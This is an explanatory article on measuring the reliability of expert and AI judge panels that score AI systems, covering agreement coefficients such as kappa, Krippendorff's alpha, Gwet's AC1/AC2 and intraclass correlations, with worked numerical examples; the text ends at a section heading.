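# How reliable are expert panels that score AI systems? Agreement between judges, missing ratings and averaged scores

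## What does a panel of expert judges produce when it scores AI systems?

An expert panel is a small group of specialists who score artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the answers those systems write, or the companies that build them. Researchers, governments and non-profit organisations use these panels when no answer key exists. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but not whether a reply to a suicidal user was good, because that depends on the clinician's school of thought, on a user nobody has met, and on consequences that take months to appear.

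Most of the scores come from three kinds of panel. Some panels are made up of clinicians who rate answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score four language models' replies to invented users in distress. Other panels rate AI capabilities. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people, because existing benchmarks covered narrow tasks and, even taken together, were not useful to policy makers. The third kind is made up of specialists in AI safety and governance who grade companies. Seven of them graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

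Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced, and that AI researchers should borrow their methods. The methods for panels come mostly from psychology and medical examining boards, where people have complained about strict and lenient markers for at least a century.

### The rating table and its two averages

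A panel produces a table of raw ratings. Each row is an item the judges rate, such as a system, one of its answers, a test question or a company. Each column is a judge, and each cell holds one rating. Most panels rate several categories separately, such as correctness, empathy or governance, and each category has its own table. For example, three psychiatrists rating 360 answers in eight categories filled 8,640 cells.

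A much smaller table can show most of what can go wrong. Three judges (A, B and C) score three systems (P, Q and R) in one category, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| System | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

All three judges rank P first, Q second and R last, with equal gaps, but no two judges give the same system the same mark.

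Readers of a published evaluation seldom see this grid. They see scores that have been averaged twice. The organisers first average the judges' marks within each category, which gives P a 4. They then average across categories. If P averages 2 in a second category, its overall score is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. The first step cancels out differences between judges, and the second lets a point gained in one category make up for a point lost in another. Whether cancelling out the judges' differences is harmless depends on why they differed, and finding that out requires examining what goes into a single mark.

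### The parts of a mark

The usual way of doing so writes a mark as a sum:

mark = overall level + item quality + judge severity + the judge's particular view of this item + chance

or, for judge j marking item i,

xᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + sⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average of all the marks. qᵢ is how far judges in general rate item i above or below that average, and sⱼ is judge j's tendency to mark all items high (positive) or low (negative). vᵢⱼ is how much higher or lower judge j rates item i than the item's quality and the judge's severity would predict, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the mark that would change if the same judge marked the same item again on another day.

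In the example μ is 3. The qualities of P, Q and R are +1, 0 and −1, and the severities of A, B and C are also +1, 0 and −1. Judge A's mark for P is therefore 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and judge C's mark for R is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The last two terms, v and e, are zero everywhere, which never happens with real judges. Suppose C gives R a 4. The mark expected from quality and severity is 1, so 3 points are left over. One round of marking cannot show whether C sees some merit in R that the others miss or clicked the wrong button, so C has to mark R again. If C gives another 4 a month later, the 3 points belong to v, and if C gives a 1, they belong to e.

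This decomposition comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides the variance of marks among its sources. Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it and makes the same distinction between effects that shift all of a judge's marks and effects that reorder the items. In their book on inconsistent judgment, Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call severity "level noise", particular views "pattern noise" and the day-to-day part "occasion noise". Their short piece for Next Big Idea Club, *Noise*, illustrates occasion noise with a courtroom judge who gives slightly different sentences when tired and hurried than when rested.

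The term q contains everything the judges have in common about an item, including mistakes they share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits it further into the item's true value and its difficulty. Its example of a difficult item is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. If an item misleads every judge in the same direction, its ratings look the same as those of an item whose quality really is higher or lower.

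The sizes of the parts vary a great deal between panels. The clearest measurement of severity comes from a British medical examination in which two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark without conferring, so any lasting gap between their marks is due to the examiners. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed 142,030 of these marks from 1,259 examiners. Differences between candidates made up about 87% of the variance they modelled, differences in strictness between examiners 12%, and differences between the examination's stations 1%. These are shares of a total that excludes v and e. In a communication skills examination, strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and the students' ability for only 10.3%, according to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*.

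Physicians who mark AI answers seem to differ in another way. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion. Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variance, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. They attribute that remainder to physicians' particular views plus chance, but it must also include real differences in quality between answers, because their model has no term for them. Two physicians looking at the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half that rate, about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement of every kind therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance, and strictness is such a small part of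 it that correcting for it would have changed almost nothing.

### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

Writers often confuse the four terms that describe how good a rating table is. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, note that even specialists often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, and they list competing definitions of each.

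Agreement is the extent to which judges give the same item the same score. The judges in the example never agree, since their scores differ in all nine comparisons of two judges on the same system. Consistency is the extent to which judges put the items in the same order with the same gaps between scores, even if some judges score higher throughout. The judges in the example are perfectly consistent.

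Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the items rather than from the judges or chance. In the example, the squared differences between the nine marks and their average of 3 add up to 12. If every mark is replaced by its system's average, so that P has three 4s, Q three 3s and R three 2s, the same sum is 6. The systems therefore account for half of the variation, and the judges' severity accounts for the other half.

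Because reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from the items, it depends on which items the panel scored. If judges A, B and C score three systems that are all exactly as good as P, each system gets 5, 4 and 3. The judges behave just as before, but none of the variation now comes from the items, so reliability falls to zero. High reliability in a panel that compared excellent systems with dreadful ones therefore doesn't guarantee that the same judges could separate the two best.

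Validity is whether the marks measure what their users take them to measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, restate the modern view that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. They name two classic threats: the marks may leave out part of what they are meant to measure, or they may reflect something else. Neither threat necessarily makes judges disagree. If all the judges misread the guidelines in the same way, their agreement will be excellent, as *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out. Worse, a shared bias can raise reliability. If every judge prefers long answers, length becomes part of q, the items spread further apart, and, as Kishore shows, the coefficient goes up while the marks become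 a poorer measure of, say, correctness.

### Slips, strictness and disputes

When two judges score the same answer differently, one may have made a mistake, one may be stricter, or they may disagree about what makes a good answer. A remedy for one of these causes does little to address the others.

A slip is a mark that the judge would take back. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists carelessness, misread instructions and faults in the marking software as causes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave written reasons. Some two months later they judged the collected labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. On 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%), at least one person rejected a label of their own. The researchers had picked pairs on which earlier labellers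 disagreed, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. Still, a good part of the apparent difference of opinion disappeared when the same people looked again. A second look, clearer instructions and better software can reduce slips.

To correct for differences in strictness, an organiser can estimate each judge's severity and adjust the marks to remove it, or pair strict judges with lenient ones so that every item gets a similar mix. McManus and colleagues prefer pairing because the raw marks can then be used and nobody has to defend an adjusted mark.

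A dispute remains after both treatments. Jafari and colleagues traced the differences between their psychiatrists largely to clinical philosophies, which each psychiatrist held coherently. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, such judges have individual truths. The correct mark for each judge is the item's shared value plus that judge's stable personal deviation, and a judge who reports it faithfully has made no error. The choice between one truth and several changes what an analyst finds. When Chew and colleagues reanalysed the sentence pairs and defined error as departing from the consensus label, the differences lay mainly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 between labellers). When they defined it as rejecting one's own earlier label, the differences lay mainly between labellers (1.19, against 0.05 between items). The reversal is clear, although four labellers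 are too few to estimate the 1.19 precisely.

How much disagreement to accept as legitimate depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. It says organisers should record and study disagreement when a task draws on personal beliefs, and otherwise find and fix the mistake behind it. A panel that scores an answer for both factual correctness and warmth is working at two different points on that spectrum.

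Judges can also appear to disagree because information is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas found that cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had about two and a half times the odds of a split verdict among the physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. These gaps explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so filling them would have limited benefit. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried matching the remedy to the cause of differing ratings in two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Extra context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of cases by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. But when they added context to every item, needed or not, disagreement rose slightly,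 by 2.06% and 3.54%.

### The decisions that rest on the marks

People use panel scores to rank AI systems, pass or fail them, track trends over the years and make forecasts. The same table of scores can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another.

A ranking needs consistency. If every judge has marked every item, severity moves all the items up or down together and drops out. The relevant reliability, for a single judge, is

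variance of q / (variance of q + variance of v + variance of e)

which is 1 in the example. The condition matters, though. If only C had marked P and only A had marked R, both systems would have scored 3 and the best would have tied with the worst.

If the panel uses a pass mark, judges must also agree on the level of the scores, so the variance of s is added to the denominator and the example's figure drops to one half. With a pass mark of 3, judge A alone would pass all three systems, B would pass P and Q, and C would pass only P. In the British examination, where each candidate receives fourteen marks, McManus and colleagues calculated that correcting for strictness would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. Of all candidates, 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

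Scores can be compared across years only if the panel's severity stays the same. The Future of Life Institute, for example, prints each company's grade beside its grade from the previous edition. Suppose that next year a judge as strict as C replaces A. P's marks become 3, 4 and 3, and its average falls from 4 to 3.33 although P has not changed. The same thing can happen with an unchanged panel, because a judge's severity can drift over time, as Peh and colleagues note. Judges can be perfectly consistent within each year and still drift between years, but having them mark some of last year's items again would reveal the change.

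No coefficient computed from the rating table can show whether a forecast is accurate. In its 2016 pilot, the OECD asked computer scientists what AI could do then and what it would be able to do five years later. Their forecasts could have agreed exactly and still been wrong, and the only way to check them was to compare them with what AI could do in 2021.

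## How is agreement between judges measured?

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons in which two judges gave an item the same mark. If there are more than two judges, the analyst compares every pair of judges on every item. For systems P, Q and R, percentage agreement is 0%. Readers can understand this figure without knowing statistics, but it counts a 5 against a 4 as complete disagreement, just like a 5 against a 1. It also counts matches that happen by luck, which even careless judges will sometimes produce.

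Since the 1950s, statisticians have devised coefficients that correct one or both of these faults. Each coefficient makes its own assumption about how often judges would agree by chance, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and worthless on another.

### Matches by luck

How often judges agree by chance depends partly on the number of possible marks, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement coefficients. Two judges who toss coins to pass or fail an answer will agree half the time, and two who choose at random among three equally likely verdicts will agree a third of the time. A pass-or-fail panel therefore tends to show higher percentage agreement than a panel using a five-point scale, even if its judges are no better.

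Agreement by chance also depends on how unevenly the marks are split between pass and fail. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of answers at random, without reading them. They will both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and both fail 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. A real panel with the same pass rate and 90% agreement agrees slightly less often than these two judges.

### The kappas

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction in 1960. It divides the agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved by the agreement beyond chance that was available:

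κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Cohen estimated pₑ by multiplying the rates at which the two judges gave each verdict, then adding the products. Suppose judge A passes 30 of 100 answers and judge B passes 40. Both pass the same 20 answers and fail the same 50, so pₒ is 0.70. The share expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35.

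A percentage and a kappa can be compared directly only if they are calculated from the same ratings. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language models with human experts who had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. A model that matched the experts 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance does not explain the whole gap. If the first and second answers win equally often, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.5, and a match rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentage also leaves out the comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them.

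Cohen's first version treats all mismatches alike. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added partial credit. The analyst chooses a penalty dₖₗ for each pair of marks k and l, with no penalty for a match, and computes

κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ dₖₗoₖₗ / Σ dₖₗeₖₗ

where oₖₗ is the share of items to which the first judge gave k and the second gave l, and eₖₗ is the share expected by chance. A common penalty is the squared difference between the marks. Judges A and B in the P, Q and R example always differ by one point. Their unweighted kappa is −0.29, because they never match, and their weighted kappa with squared differences is 0.57.

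Both versions take exactly two judges. Joseph Fleiss published a formula for larger panels in 1971. If r judges mark each of n items, and rᵢₖ of them put item i in class k, then

pₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(rᵢₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1)) and pₑ = Σₖ πₖ²

where πₖ is the share of all marks that fall in class k. The first expression is the share of matching pairs. If two judges pass an answer and a third fails it, one pair in three matches. The second uses the pooled marks of the whole panel, not each judge's own habits, which makes Fleiss' kappa an extension of an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a good deal of confusion in later papers. Only the counts enter the formula, so different judges may mark different items as long as every item gets the same number of marks.

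### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed his coefficient for the analysis of media content, started from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two marks for the same item. Dₑ is the average difference between any two marks in the table, whichever items they belong to. For numerical marks, each difference is squared before averaging.

System P has the marks 5, 4 and 3. The squared differences between them are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. The marks for Q and R have the same gaps, so Dₒ is 2. Pooling all nine marks gives 36 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 108, so Dₑ is 108/36 = 3. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, although exact agreement is 0%. Two marks for the same system are on average closer together than two marks picked at random, and alpha measures how much closer.

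When alpha is calculated with squared differences, it is the simplest kind of intraclass correlation, a family of coefficients that split up the variance of the marks, as Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha*. The underlying model includes each item's quality but not the judges' severity, so it counts differences in severity as error. This is why three judges who rank the items identically can have an alpha of only 0.33.

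The analyst can change the definition of a difference to suit the scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives one for each common type:

- For unordered classes, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.
- For ranks, it depends on how many marks the panel placed between the two ranks.
- For numbers with equal steps, it is (c − k)².
- For quantities with a true zero, it is ((c − k) / (c + k))².

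His worked example has four judges, twelve items, ratings from 1 to 5 and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.74 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks, 0.85 as evenly spaced numbers and 0.80 as quantities with a true zero. A published alpha is therefore incomplete unless the difference function is reported with it.

Alpha and weighted kappa can differ even when both use squared differences. Judges A and C rank P, Q and R identically, but A marks two points higher throughout. Their weighted kappa is 0.25 and their alpha is 0. Kappa's chance term is based on the difference between a random mark by A and a random mark by C, so it already includes part of the gap in severity. Alpha's chance term is based on two random marks from the common pool. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version for anyone who wants to know whether other judges would reproduce the marks,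 though they say the choice rarely matters much in practice. In their study with 18 judges, it never changed the result beyond the third decimal. The difference can be larger on panels of two or three experts with very different severities.

The main options take the following data.

| Coefficient | Judges | Marks | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two or more | Any, but only exact matches count | Uses the pairs that exist |
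| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered classes | Drops the item |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered classes or numbers | Drops the item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number per item | Unordered classes | Not in the original formula |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Classes, ranks or numbers | Uses items with at least two marks |

### An alpha below zero

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that marks for the same item lie as far apart as marks picked at random. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the usual reading of a negative value, "systematic disagreement". Krippendorff lists sampling error as a second cause. It is tempting to conclude that the judges ranked the items in opposite ways, but they may not have done so at all:

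| System | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every judge puts P exactly one point above Q. The squared differences between judges within each system are 4, 1 and 9, so their average, Dₒ, is 4.67. The squared differences across all fifteen pairs of the six pooled marks average 4.33. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4.67/4.33 = −0.08. It is negative because two marks for the same system always come from different judges, who here differ widely in severity, while some of the pooled pairs come from a single judge marking both systems and are only one point apart.

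Now suppose that one judge gives P a 5 and Q a 4, and a second judge gives P a 4 and Q a 5. The judges rank P and Q in opposite orders, and alpha is −0.5. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's marks and recomputing alpha. This raises alpha to 1 in the first table but leaves it at −0.5 here. A negative alpha, such as the one Jafari and colleagues report for their psychiatrists, needs this check before anyone takes it as evidence of opposite rankings.

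The size of a negative alpha is also hard to interpret, because the lowest possible value depends on the number of items and judges. With squared differences and a full table of n items and m judges, the minimum is −(n − 1) / (n(m − 1)), which alpha reaches when all items have the same average. This is −0.5 for two items and two judges, but about −0.15 for nine items and seven judges, so an alpha of −0.08 from the larger panel would be more than halfway from zero to the minimum.

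### When nearly all marks fall in one class

Most AI answers that safety judges see are harmless, and most answers by a good medical chatbot are correct. Kappa and alpha give strange results on such lopsided data. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two judges decide whether each of 125 people has a trait.

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
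|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| A: absent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The judges agree on 118 of 125 people, or 94.4%. Chance agreement is 0.984 × 0.96 + 0.016 × 0.04 = 94.5%, so Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Gwet and many others consider it a paradox that a coefficient can be near zero when judges almost always agree.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. When one class is very common, judges can often agree and often be right without being able to tell the classes apart, so the real test is whether they identify the same rare cases. They show that kappa in such cases is close to the share of one judge's rare verdicts that the other judge repeats. That share is zero in Gwet's table, because A and B gave seven "absent" verdicts in total but never to the same person. If the judges instead agreed on three absences and 115 presences, with the same seven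 disputes, percentage agreement would still be 94.4%, but kappa would rise to 0.43.

Results from AI judges show that a few verdicts can greatly change alpha. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had language models judge the same 300 answers in six languages. On whether an answer was a refusal, Command-A agreed with itself across languages 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. A single differing verdict among the 1,800 would produce both figures. Gemini had almost the same percentage, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86, so the few refusals it reported must have been mostly on the same answers across languages. GPT-4o-mini always agreed with itself, but its alpha is undefined because it gave the same verdict every time, which makes Dₑ zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement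 beside the corrected coefficient, since neither is enough alone.

Gwet proposed a different chance term. In his model a judge either knows the right class or guesses, and two judges can match by luck only if at least one of them guesses. Kappa, he objects, treats every mark as a possible guess. He estimates the probability of guessing from the spread of the marks. With two classes, and π as the share of marks in one of them, this probability is 4π(1 − π), and guesses match half the time. For q classes the formulas are

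AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) and pₑ = (1/(q − 1)) Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

In Gwet's table π is 0.972, so pₑ is only 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94. AC1 also did better than kappa in his simulations. When 95% of simulated people had the trait and each judge guessed 5% of the time, kappa fell short of the true value by 32 to 39% on average, and AC1 by less than 1%. But his simulated judges behaved exactly as his model assumes, in that they were always right unless they guessed, and they guessed each class equally often.

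In practice, careless judges may guess the common class. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some judges mark at random. For the two judges who pass 95% of answers unread, true chance agreement is 90.5%, but Gwet's formula puts it at 9.5%, so their AC1 is 0.90 while their kappa is 0. AC1 is also a poor measure of agreement on rare cases. It is still 0.94 in the altered table, where the judges do agree on three absences.

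AC2 extends AC1 to ordered or numerical marks by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of marks gets a weight between 0 and 1. The observed term becomes the average weight over pairs of judges, and the chance term becomes (W / (q(q − 1))) Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ), where W is the sum of the weights over all q² pairs of marks. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) used AC2 for *ChemExplain*, a set of AI-written chemistry questions. Eight chemists rated 600 of the questions in four categories from 1 to 5, with averages between 4.42 and 4.75. Because the ratings clustered near the top, Chen and colleagues chose AC2, with weights based on squared differences, over kappa and alpha. AC2 averaged 0.913, and they concluded that the chemists had applied the criteria consistently.

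AC2 alone cannot support that conclusion. If two judges each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every question, their average squared difference is 0.5. With weights based on squared differences on a five-point scale, their AC2 is 0.94. The chemists surely did better than that, but the evidence comes from another part of the study. They gave an average score of 3.68 to 60 questions that an AI judge had rejected, without knowing of the rejection, and 4.53 to the accepted questions. So, at least as a group, they could tell better questions from worse.

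An organiser who mainly wants to know how often a second expert would give a similar mark can use AC2 or the percentage agreement. If the panel's job is to catch rare harmful answers, the most direct figure is the share of "harmful" verdicts that a second judge repeats. The corresponding share for "absent" verdicts is 0 of 7 in Gwet's original table and 6 of 13 in the altered one.

### Customary cut-offs

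Two sets of cut-offs dominate published work. Krippendorff suggested in 1980 that values above 0.80 indicate good reliability and that values between 0.67 and 0.80 allow only tentative conclusions. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch had attached labels to kappa three years earlier, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists in full:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
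| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. Neither set of thresholds is based on a calculation of how much harm a given amount of disagreement does, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide, and medical researchers adopted them. Krippendorff's figures spread from content analysis to research on language through a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta. According to Artstein and Poesio, his original wording about 0.67 was very cautious, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

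How much agreement is enough depends on how the ratings will be used. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients poorly predicted whether a computer could learn from people's labels. Many random errors did little damage, but a few systematic disagreements could mislead the program. Similarly, random errors tend to cancel out in a panel's average, but a bias shared by several judges does not.

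Cut-offs also don't account for the choices made in calculating a coefficient. In Krippendorff's example, treating the marks as evenly spaced numbers instead of unordered classes raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.85, across the 0.80 line, without changing a single mark. The labels also don't transfer from one coefficient to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. If the labels were applied to AC1, the two judges who passed 95% of the answers unread would be rated as having "almost perfect" agreement.

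Testing whether a coefficient differs from zero cannot replace a cut-off. Cohen wrote in 1960 that knowing only that kappa shows agreement beyond chance is trivial, because one expects far more than that of a measurement.

### Intervals and reporting

A confidence interval shows how much a coefficient might change if the panel had scored other items of the same kind. Hughes computes it by resampling, or bootstrapping. From a table with n items, a computer draws n rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates alpha from the new table's Dₒ and the original Dₑ. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the alphas form the interval.

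Hughes treats the marks on Krippendorff's twelve items as unordered classes and gets an alpha of 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. By Landis and Koch's labels, that interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Removing a single item, to which the four judges gave four different marks, raises alpha to 0.86 and narrows the interval to between 0.66 and 1.00. The interval also depends on the resampling method. In Hughes's simulations, a different resampling procedure that Krippendorff recommends gave intervals that were far too narrow. They contained the true value 74% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

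Resampling works badly when there are very few items. All three rows of the P, Q and R table have the same Dₒ, so every resampled table has an alpha of 0.33 and the interval has no width, which wrongly suggests that three systems are enough to determine alpha exactly. If items belong together, such as four systems' answers to one question, the computer should draw the whole group at once. Since only the items are resampled, the interval does not show how alpha might vary with a different set of judges.

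The coefficients measure different things, so the choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six language models with human judges on a legal research task marked from 1 to 4. Prometheus2-8x7B had a higher alpha than LLaMA2-70B, 0.43 against 0.32. But LLaMA2-70B had the higher Spearman's rank correlation, 0.68 against 0.53, where 1 means that two judges order all items alike. LLaMA2-70B gave the same mark as the humans 26% of the time. A judge that ranks answers much as humans do, but marks more harshly or more leniently, would produce figures like these.

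The nine marks for P, Q and R give an even wider range.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 67% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered classes | −0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences, average of the three pairs | 0.46 |
| Gwet's AC2, squared differences | 0.56 |
| Spearman's rank correlation, any two judges | 1.00 |

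Organisers could make the same panel look hopeless or perfect by choosing a different measure from this list. They should therefore choose the main coefficient before they see the marks, and name its difference function or weights. For each category, a useful report gives that coefficient with its interval, the exact agreement and, on a rating scale, the agreement within one point. It also shows how often the panel used each mark, to reveal a skewed table, and each judge's average, to reveal differences in severity. A rank correlation or another measure of consistency shows whether the judges at least ordered the items alike. With a panel of three or seven experts, the organisers can often publish the whole rating table without names, so that readers can calculate other measures themselves.

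All of these figures assume that the judges worked alone. Krippendorff's rules, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require at least three judges, chosen by stated criteria, who follow written instructions fixed in advance and do not confer. If the judges discuss their marks first, the coefficient partly measures the effect of the discussion. Experts who have worked together for years may agree because of what they know about the project rather than because the instructions are clear, so outsiders given the same instructions might not reproduce their marks.

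## How many judges make an average reliable?

A panel's average can be dependable even if the judges often differ, because their individual errors partly cancel. Low agreement between two judges therefore doesn't settle whether a panel's scores are any use. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can describe one judge's marks or the average of several, and it lets an organiser work out in advance how many judges a panel needs. It is a share of variance:

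ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

If error varies as much as the items do, the ICC is 0.5. When people use the scores to compare items, the ICC is also the expected correlation between two judges, or between the averages of two panels of the same size (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022, *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*). If the ICC for the mean of three judges is 0.75, the averages from a second panel of three should correlate at about 0.75 with those from the first.

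The versions of the ICC differ mainly in what counts as error. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) described six versions, and *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) expanded the list to ten.

### Agreement or consistency

Unlike the consistency version, the agreement version counts differences in the judges' severity as error. Both versions split the variation in the rating table into mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of values free to vary.

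In the table for P, Q and R, differences between the systems account for 6 of the 12 points of squared variation, and differences in the judges' severity account for the other 6. Dividing each 6 by 2, one less than the number of systems or judges, gives a mean square of 3 for both systems and judges. No variation is left over, so the residual mean square is 0.

With n items and k judges, and MSI, MSJ and MSE for the mean squares of items, judges and residual, the formulas are

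consistency, one judge = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE) = 3/3 = 1.0

agreement, one judge = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSJ − MSE)) = 3/6 = 0.50

agreement, mean of k judges = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (MSJ − MSE)/n) = 3/4 = 0.75

The consistency figure, 1.0, is the relevant one when scores are used to rank systems. When systems have to reach a pass mark, the relevant one is the agreement figure, which is 0.75 if the decision is based on the panel's average score and 0.50 if it is based on the score of one judge from the same pool.

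The 0.75 is a worst case because it applies when the pass mark equals the systems' average score. Few judges would disagree about whether a system clears a pass mark far below that average. An analyst can account for this by adding the squared distance between the pass mark and the average to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The variance between the systems is 1 and the error variance of the three-judge mean is 1/3, so with a pass mark 1.5 away from the average, the coefficient rises to (1 + 2.25) / (1 + 2.25 + 0.33) = 0.91.

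John Bartko argued in the 1970s that only agreement between judges, not consistency, should count as reliability. Shrout and Fleiss called that restriction unwarranted and gave a counter-example in which the same judges mark every item and a researcher correlates their average marks with another variable. A strict panel lowers every average by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. A coefficient that penalises strictness would therefore understate how useful the marks are.

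Shrout and Fleiss also showed how much the choice matters. They computed all six versions from a single table in which four judges marked six items:

| Version | One judge | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| Different judges for each item | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Consistency is much higher than agreement in this table because the judges differed greatly in severity. The mean square for judges was about 32 times the residual mean square.

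The version in the top row suits studies in which each item has its own set of judges, so that nobody can separate a judge's severity from their view of a particular item. It is misleading when the same judges mark every item, because it then estimates neither agreement nor consistency, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation*. For P, Q and R, this version gives 0.40. Liljequist and colleagues suggest computing all three single-judge versions as a check. If they are nearly equal, differences in severity are probably negligible, but if consistency is clearly higher than agreement, researchers should report both.

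### One judge or several, these judges or any

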